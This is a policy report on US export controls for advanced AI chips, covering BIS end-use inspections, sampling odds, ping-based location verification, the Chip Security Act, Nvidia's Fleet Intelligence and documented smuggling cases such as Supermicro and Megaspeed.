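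The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three grades, and a supervisor in Washington decides. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the rules. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another company. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or nobody could find the business. Of 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia and Belarus, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the one in five that were not favourable as evidence that its checks work. This share is evidence that the specialists chose suspicious targets, but it doesn't measure diversion among the shipments they didn't select.

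Supervisors can grade a check only on what is in its file. In 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely, the case system lacked supporting records or evidence from the site. When asked, specialists produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

### When a government refuses a visit

A US export control officer has no police powers in Malaysia or China. Entering a company's premises without the host government's agreement could violate that country's sovereignty, and the company could refuse entry. Some governments let officers arrange visits directly with the buyer, while others want notice or send their own officials along.

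China places some of the strictest limits on these checks. Under a 2004 understanding between the US and Chinese governments, BIS sends each request for a check to China's Ministry of Commerce, which contacts the company, sets the date and accompanies the officer. The ministry can therefore block a check by never setting a date, and companies always know about an inspection in advance.

When BIS cannot complete a check on a company, it can add the company to the Unverified List. The company can then no longer receive goods under licence exceptions. To receive goods that need no licence, it must sign a statement about what it will do with them and agree to cooperate with future checks. The exporter must also file an export declaration whatever the shipment is worth, so listing a company gives BIS more records about it.

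On 7 October 2022, the day it announced the AI chip controls, BIS also set a timetable for responding to governments that block checks. If the host government has prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, where the company would need a licence for most or all US-controlled goods and would usually be refused. A government that delays checks therefore puts its country's companies at risk, even if they have done nothing wrong.

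The policy seems to have worked in China, at least at first. BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). In December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing visits. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the improvement can't all be credited to the policy. The number of approved verifications fell back to 174 in fiscal 2024.

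BIS has had trouble not only getting permission for checks but also completing them and acting on the results. Of the 642 checks it approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its case system when the auditors looked, including 23 that officers had never carried out. In 13 other cases, the check had an unfavourable result but BIS had not added the Chinese parties to the internal watch list it uses to screen licence applications. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the software can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but accepted both recommendations.

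The threat of listing is also weaker if BIS doesn't use it. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks in the Russia audit led to a place on the Unverified List. One company had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but no one in Washington followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

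### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, at a time when BIS was handling about 30,500 licence applications a year. The other 1,786 took place after shipment, too late to prevent the sale.

BIS doesn't say how many of these visits concerned advanced chips. Its annual figures divide the checks into the two kinds but not by product. A law that President Trump signed in August 2025 may lead to more detail. It requires the Commerce Department to send Congress a yearly report on licence applications and end-use checks for high-risk countries, according to IPWatchdog's *New Law Requires Commerce to Report on Export of Key Tech* (2025). The first report was due by August 2026, subject to funding.

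In fiscal 2024, BIS selected about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification. BIS objects to such comparisons because most American exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or pose no security risk. That objection is fair, and a better denominator would be the number of controlled chip shipments, which BIS could calculate. The inspector general asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS declined, saying a target would push officers to rush.

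Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the fiscal 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported only 12 such officers in June 2025, which would mean about 135 visits each in a year, on top of their other work. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, described one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia. In countries without an officer, BIS may ask the Commerce Department's trade-promotion staff to make the visit. In a study of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that this creates a conflict, because the same official might introduce an American seller to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

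The number of enforcement officials abroad has since risen to 25, and the administration has asked Congress for many more. Kessler gave the enforcement figures below, and the bureau totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
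| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress at a hearing that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. An agency that depends on fines might prefer large cases against American companies to visits that find nothing wrong, but monitoring also requires those visits.

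Earlier staffing increases helped export controls less than the totals suggest. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but more than half of the added positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. The unit that handles licensing grew from 217 positions to 218. About 9 per cent of positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

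### How many chips to count

An officer inspecting a large data centre doesn't have time to check every chip, and doesn't need to. Suppose an exporter shipped 10,000 chips to a site and 200 have gone missing. The officer picks serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those chips.

Each sampled chip has a 98 per cent chance of being present, so the chance that all 20 chips in a sample are present is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. An officer who checks 20 chips therefore has about a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. That chance rises to about 87 per cent with a sample of 100 and roughly 95 per cent with a sample of 150.

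For a given sample size, the chance of finding a gap depends heavily on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 100 would do almost as well. But if the operator had diverted only 20 of the 10,000 chips, a sample of 100 would find a gap just 18 per cent of the time. Random sampling is therefore much more likely to catch an operator who resells chips in bulk than one who diverts a few.

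The officer has to draw the sample from the exporter's list. A sample of 100 machines picked from those in the hall can't include any that are missing.

Chips also come in servers of eight, so 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. A smuggler would probably take 25 whole servers rather than remove single chips from 200. An officer who opens 13 servers and checks all 104 chips inside has only 13 chances of picking a missing server, so the chance of finding a gap is about 23 per cent. The officer would have to check one chip in each of 100 servers to raise that chance to close to 87 per cent.

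### What an inspection can miss

These percentages assume that the officer always recognises a missing chip. But operators often know about a visit days or weeks ahead, which is long enough to borrow servers from another data centre and return them afterwards. A metal case with the right label also looks like a server from the aisle, and smugglers have used non-functional replicas to get through inspections, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* by the British think tank BISI.

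An officer can catch some substitutes by reading serial numbers, if they are the right ones. The sticker on the outside identifies only the case. Software can read the chip's own number, but only when the server is running, so the officer has to watch an operator query the machine and compare the result with the exporter's records. Even then, the operator controls what appears on the screen. If the officer spots only one substitute in four, the chance that a sample of 100 exposes the missing 2 per cent drops from 87 per cent to about 39 per cent.

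A perfect count is also valid only for the day of the visit. The operator can move the servers the next morning, and with its present staff, BIS may not return for years.

Random visits at short notice can reduce this problem. If an operator sends 200 chips away for three months of the year but has them back by January, an inspection every January finds nothing. A visit on a random day has a one-in-four chance of falling while the chips are away, which gives about a 22 per cent chance of discovery with a sample of 100. Four random visits a year raise that to roughly 62 per cent. The notice has to be shorter than the time it takes to bring the chips back, which may be a few hours if they are across town.

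Scheduled visits let the operator have the inventory and the right staff ready, so the officer can count more chips. They also mean that an operator that has sold its chips must pay to borrow or fake replacements each time. Short-notice visits work best as a supplement to scheduled ones. BIS could include a right of access in licences for the five countries that now need them, but it couldn't make a short-notice visit in China while the ministry sets the dates.

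Cost limits these checks. Avellar would keep on-site inspection for high-risk exports and use auditor-directed video tours for others, but notes that an operator could stage the tour or feed the auditor synthetic video. She also suggests private auditors, though no system exists yet to accredit them. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes a comparison of inspections with remote checks that time a chip's replies. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the remote checks did. CSET still recommends a few physical inspections alongside the remote checks, because someone has to go and look when a chip appears to be in the wrong place.

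### Checking a chipmaking tool

A chip factory has so few DUV immersion lithography machines, which print patterns using deep-ultraviolet light, that an officer can check every one rather than a sample. The toolmaker's service engineers may also already know whether a machine has moved. Smaller tools and spare parts, however, are easier to divert.

Establishing what the factory makes is difficult because the same lithography machine can print chips for cars or, with repeated exposures, for AI servers. In 2025 BIS ended an arrangement that let Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China receive American tools without individual licences, and it now controls the capacity and technology level of those plants. To check capacity, an officer needs to know how many wafers the plant processes each month. Checking the technology level requires production records or samples of the finished chips, which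 manufacturers guard closely, and enough engineering knowledge to interpret them. Kessler has asked for 38 more positions in the licensing unit, to add engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement.

After an inspection, a data centre operator who wants to cheat has to move the chips or let someone else use them, whereas a chipmaker can change its production recipe without moving any machines.

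## Locating chips after delivery

Ping-based location verification would let a regulator check chips' locations remotely every day, between inspections, by timing how quickly they respond to trusted servers. A quick response proves that a chip is near a server, but it doesn't reveal who is using the chip. The method also can't locate chips that don't respond.

### How the timing works

Each chip needs a secret key, a long number that the manufacturer builds in and nobody should be able to read out. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a signature came from that chip, but not to forge one.

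The trusted servers, called landmarks, are in known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, which gives the length of the exchange, and checks the signature to confirm which chip answered. Because the number is different every time, the owner can't record the chip's answers in advance and play them back from a machine near the landmark.

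Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. It is usually much nearer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. The round trip also includes the time the chip takes to sign, and every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance.

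Each landmark places the chip within a circle, so using several narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), earlier research found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and the system's operator could rent them from cloud companies.

### Singapore and Shenzhen

Suppose a cloud company says that its H200s are in Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore pings one of them. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres, so it can't be in China. A round trip through fibre to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

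A smuggler couldn't disguise the location of a chip in Shenzhen by leaving a computer in Singapore to receive the landmark's messages and forward them. The chip itself has to sign each number, so each message still has to make the whole trip.

If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes Shenzhen, Bangkok, Manila and Singapore itself. The chip may be in China, or it may be in Singapore and the reply was delayed by a congested connection or deliberately by the owner. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. AI Frontiers points out that an owner who adds a lot of delay produces a suspiciously large area, perhaps the whole globe, which is a reason to investigate.

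This works well enough for export controls because an operator whose chips are in the right place can usually show it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from the narrower problem of showing that it isn't in a restricted country. One fast reply is enough for the narrower problem if the landmark is closer to the chip than the border is. That is easy in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the city within about 1.3 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signing or network delays.

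Timing is also too imprecise to tell nearby places apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports, citing CSET, that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres). Johor Bahru, in a part of Malaysia with many data centres, is about 20 kilometres from central Singapore. Moving a chip across the border would now normally require a new licence, but it could be done without clearly changing the chip's reply time.

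The figure of 200 kilometres per millisecond applies to ordinary fibre. Radio links and hollow fibre carry signals at close to 300, which cuts the minimum response time for Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would therefore use the higher speed. Using typical internet speeds gives a smaller area where the chip could be, but it is riskier. IAPS warns that an adversary could answer faster than the regulator expects by using private fibre, which avoids congestion and roundabout routes.

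### The alternatives, and what CSET found

IAPS puts the accuracy of satellite positioning at roughly 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing methods. But equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and satellite signals often don't reach inside a data centre.

Internet addresses are also easy to misread. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that the owner could have routed traffic through China while the hardware was elsewhere. An owner could just as easily route traffic from chips in China through Singapore, so a Singapore address doesn't prove that a chip is there.

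An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system in which neighbouring machines check on one another. A machine that is removed from the group stops responding to the others, which would catch someone who sold a few servers, but perhaps not someone who moved the whole group.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough comparison of methods for locating chips. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation: satellite positioning, network-based methods and ping-based verification. The authors judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.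 The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

CSET's simulation compared only inspections and ping-based checks, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This is a strong result for a model, but it doesn't replace a trial in which smugglers try to beat the system.

CSET describes the cost as feasible but non-trivial. IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 35 to 40 H200s. That estimate for software and servers may leave out much of the expense of the arrangement CSET recommends, which also includes an outside operator and physical inspections to follow up leads.

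CSET advises BIS to begin by letting companies choose among methods that meet the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose. CSET also wants one body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and to report any found elsewhere. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. For the servers, CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

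CSET endorses location checks with reservations. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The main difficulties are coarse accuracy, chips that don't respond, and stolen keys.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

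A chip can't sign a reply while it is switched off, so ping-based checks don't cover chips on a ship or in a warehouse. BIS would learn of a diversion only when the chips failed to come online on time. In an offline data centre, even a working chip may never receive the landmark's message.

Smugglers would probably stop diverted chips from reporting their location rather than fake it. A Chinese data centre can run a chip without letting it contact a landmark server, so the regulator would receive no signal from China. It would see only that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had stopped responding or had never responded.

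Location checks are useful only if the regulator has a list of which chips should respond and who is responsible for each. IAPS therefore recommends combining the checks with a central chip registry. Honest operators' chips will respond, and the regulator can ask about the rest.

The list of chips that fail to respond could be long. Suppose 500,000 chips abroad have to respond once a month and 1 per cent don't, because they are broken, in storage or disconnected. BIS would have 5,000 chips to account for, or 625 eight-chip servers if all the chips in a server fail to respond together. It has too few inspectors to look for each one. An email from the operator might explain most of the missing responses, but then BIS would again be relying on the operator's word.

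IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working or slows down if nobody can verify its location. Smugglers who avoided location checks would lose some or all of the chip's performance, but a network fault or a mistake in the registry could also shut down a legitimate customer's data centre.

A more technical threat is that someone could extract a chip's secret key and put it in another machine near the landmark, which would answer while the real chip runs elsewhere. The reply would be fast and correctly signed, so its timing wouldn't reveal the fraud. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, so most resellers couldn't do it, but a government perhaps could.

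In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. In their small-scale tests, the method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. It is much less certain whether it would work with hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, or after years of wear.

### The Chip Security Act

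The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills cleared for the annual defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks, or a substitute for them, on advanced chips sent abroad. CSIS describes the original 2025 bill as covering chips under entry 3A090 and computers under 4A090. The fullest recent text is the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, and the final wording may differ.

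The bill allows methods other than pinging. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the product, as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

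Supporters disagree about who would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the bill as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department, while the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reads it as letting companies decide. Under the quoted wording, the Secretary of Commerce must require a mechanism, which seems to give the department the final decision, but the department could use that power to let companies choose from several options, as CSET in effect advises.

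The choice matters because some options are much weaker than others. Eastland describes the bill as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET judged inventory software not secure enough. If the department accepted it, a company could comply with a method that a determined smuggler can defeat. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", which doesn't require surprise visits.

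The deadlines have lengthened since the bill first appeared.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| BIS must receive reports of failed checks | 180 days after enactment | Final rule within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
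| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Obligatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the President signs the bill in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030, though the department can move faster. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't automatically cover chips already installed abroad.

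The duty to report may be the most useful part. CSIS summarised the 2025 bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The March text would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a product has not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have to be explained or reported even without evidence that it was in China. Evidence of tampering or faked locations would also have to be reported.

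The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues the record should be compulsory. Without one, BIS would receive reports of failures from many companies but have no overall list to check them against.

BIS has accepted the timing method before. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the vetted data-centre programme in the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule required applicants to show that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based verification as one way to do it.

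### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview with MIT Technology Review.

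Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests to confirm it. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill can work. Still, Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that it could develop a system to send limited data, including location, and it now offers one. This makes it hard to argue that location reporting is infeasible. A fairer complaint is that it is untested, which CSET's proposed testing period would address.

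When the bill appeared, Joseph Hoefer, a Washington lobbyist, made a broader case against it in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). He argued that owners could route pings through proxy networks, that the cost would fall mainly on law-abiding companies, and that a chip's location means little unless one knows whom it serves. The proxy argument works against location checks based on internet addresses but fails against those based on timing, because a proxy can only make a distant chip look farther away.

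Hoefer's point about cost is stronger, since honest companies would do most of the reporting and smugglers would do none. IAPS replies that better tracking could reduce the need for licence requirements that cover whole countries. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a seller with customers in Malaysia, says his company would promise to use tracking software if it helped customers get approval for chips. Tracking would not address Hoefer's last point.

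### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool to help customers manage their chips, and made it generally available in May 2026. An open-source program that the customer installs on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

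According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the program collects power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay. The delay gives an approximate location. In TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official described measuring the delay against servers that Nvidia operates. This is a form of ping-based verification, but Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers used to locate them, the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid.

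The proof of identity is weaker on older chips. TecnoAndroid reports that the software works on three generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but that only the newer two offer cryptographic attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and condition. For Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, the regulator apparently has to trust software on a server that the customer controls.

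On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States. Earlier that month it had reportedly required South-East Asian providers to enrol before becoming official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Martin reports that the software is free and that Nvidia will continue its own checks at customers' sites.

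Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked the number and that Nvidia hasn't published a total to compare it with. The announcement also left out when the requirement starts, which chips it covers and what happens to a company that refuses. A front company that doesn't present itself as a cloud provider might avoid the requirement.

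It isn't entirely clear who sees the locations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, even though the service runs in Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says customers can use the tool during a BIS audit to prove where their chips are, but it hasn't said whether BIS will receive data at other times. If BIS doesn't, the tool makes inspections easier but doesn't give officials the continuous view that CSET's system would.

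Nvidia also hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations in those audits, so outsiders have no good basis for judging how accurate or secure the readings are. Published outside testing has covered a different Nvidia tool, DCGM Exporter, which companies use to monitor chips in servers. Lava found a serious flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring. Many operators had also left the tool open to anyone on the internet, exposing chip models and unique identifiers. Nvidia has fixed the flaw. The finding is a reason to test Fleet Intelligence before regulators rely on it, though it doesn't show that Fleet Intelligence has similar weaknesses.

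### Privacy and trust

Critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal from the 1990s for a backdoor into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a timing system would not reveal a chip's exact location or anything about how a customer uses it. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says companies already collect more sensitive data about their chips, such as power consumption and temperature.

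Burga's reply is right about a bare timing check, which needs only a signature and a clock, but it is less convincing about Fleet Intelligence, which sends power and configuration data along with the delay. A chip's power use over several weeks can show when a customer is busy and how heavily it uses its hardware. Customers worried about this would have reason to prefer a separate location check, run by a third party, that leaves out the power and configuration data.

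Foreign buyers may also fear that a chip that reports to American servers will one day be controlled through them. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or "kill switches", hidden means of disabling them remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking location by timing needs neither, and that the bill doesn't require them.

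Foreign buyers may also wonder whether stricter rules will follow. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Region locking would also allow chips to be disabled remotely. The present bill contains no kill switch, but its supporters can't promise that Congress will never add one.

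## Finding diverted chips and estimating their number

The United States doesn't yet require AI chips to report their location, so investigators have to find diverted chips by other means. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Feldgoise's interview with Tavenner. Nobody knows how many schemes they have missed, which is the main reason estimates of how many chips have been diverted vary widely.

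### Where the leads come from

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and the results of end-use checks. Licensing data is least useful where sellers generally need no licence, as in Malaysia and Singapore until November 2026.

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a whole smuggling route, but officials have to suspect a shipment before they add one.

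Journalists often start with sellers in China, where selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal, so dealers advertise them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects this reporting. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and one vendor described an order of 2,000 chips.

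Smugglers have also told reporters how they get past inspections. An investigation by The Information, a technology news site, found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines. Gregory Allen cited the investigation in written testimony to the House science committee.

Trade statistics can reveal diversion without an informant, because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it could also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods originated, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a Malaysian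 server is sold through a dealer in Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia and Malaysia an export to Hong Kong.

### Three routes in the C4ADS report

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the research group C4ADS, describes three ways that restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. It draws on searches of Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers.

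Chinese universities and research institutes buy some restricted chips directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they bought at least 56, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were a small part of contracts that went through little-known companies. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Chinese public bodies publish many of their purchases, so researchers can search those records for restricted chips. According to Fakti.bg, Reuters did a similar search in November 2026 and found data-centre projects worth about $3.2 billion in more than 150 tenders, contracts and company filings. That figure is the value of whole projects, some of them only planned, so it is a poor guide to how many chips arrived.

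Other chips pass through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS found 50 such shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Vietnam's chip-testing plants give a shipment from Taiwan a plausible reason to stop there (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, the day accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. Some of the customs records gave no weight or freight cost, and some gave suspiciously round values.

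The third route is through companies that hide who owns them. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. That sum covers all of Megaspeed's imports, and Nvidia has found much of the hardware in the company's data centres, but Tom's Hardware treats the whole sum as chips that went to China.

The university purchases and the 50 shipments total about $15 million, enough for roughly 500 chips at the price the universities paid. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that a document named. Its data is therefore more useful for learning how chips are diverted than for estimating their number.

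### The $2.5 billion server case

In the largest case so far, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them to China. Prosecutors say explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, but other passages of the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, suggest that they think most of the servers ended up there. The Vanguard USA reports that a broker has pleaded guilty.

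The seller's own check on the buyer should have stopped this. According to the indictment, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying, which is the kind of mismatch BIS tells exporters to look for. But prosecutors say Company-1 placed its orders at the direction of the defendants, some of whom worked for the exporter. A company's compliance check does little good if the people making the sale are part of the scheme, so someone outside the company has to check too.

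BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. Epoch AI doesn't say in its account what first made BIS suspicious. Senator Cotton's office published a letter that cites press coverage of the arrests and argues for the Chip Security Act. Location checks might have helped, since thousands of servers would not have come online at Company-1's address.

Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over B300 exports to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the alleged scheme used a Taiwanese server trader that was on a list of approved buyers. If the charges are right, the trader passed the initial check and nobody monitored it closely enough afterwards.

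### Megaspeed

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation in 2023, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Megaspeed's original parent was 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Swiftdata, a Singapore company whose ownership is still unclear, bought Megaspeed later in 2023.

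Four days is very little time to trace a company's owners. A thorough check before the first sale might have settled whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. If it did, sales to it needed a licence.

A later count did find a discrepancy. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit.

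The US Commerce Department had already opened an inquiry in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade for diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation.

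BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after the inquiry began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the delay, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that the department was holding back more than 100 names to avoid a confrontation with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. An exporter who checked a customer against the list during that time and found no match therefore learned less than usual about the customer.

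Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. One of the six other companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that lent money to Megaspeed. Alibaba told Reuters that Apex has never diverted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

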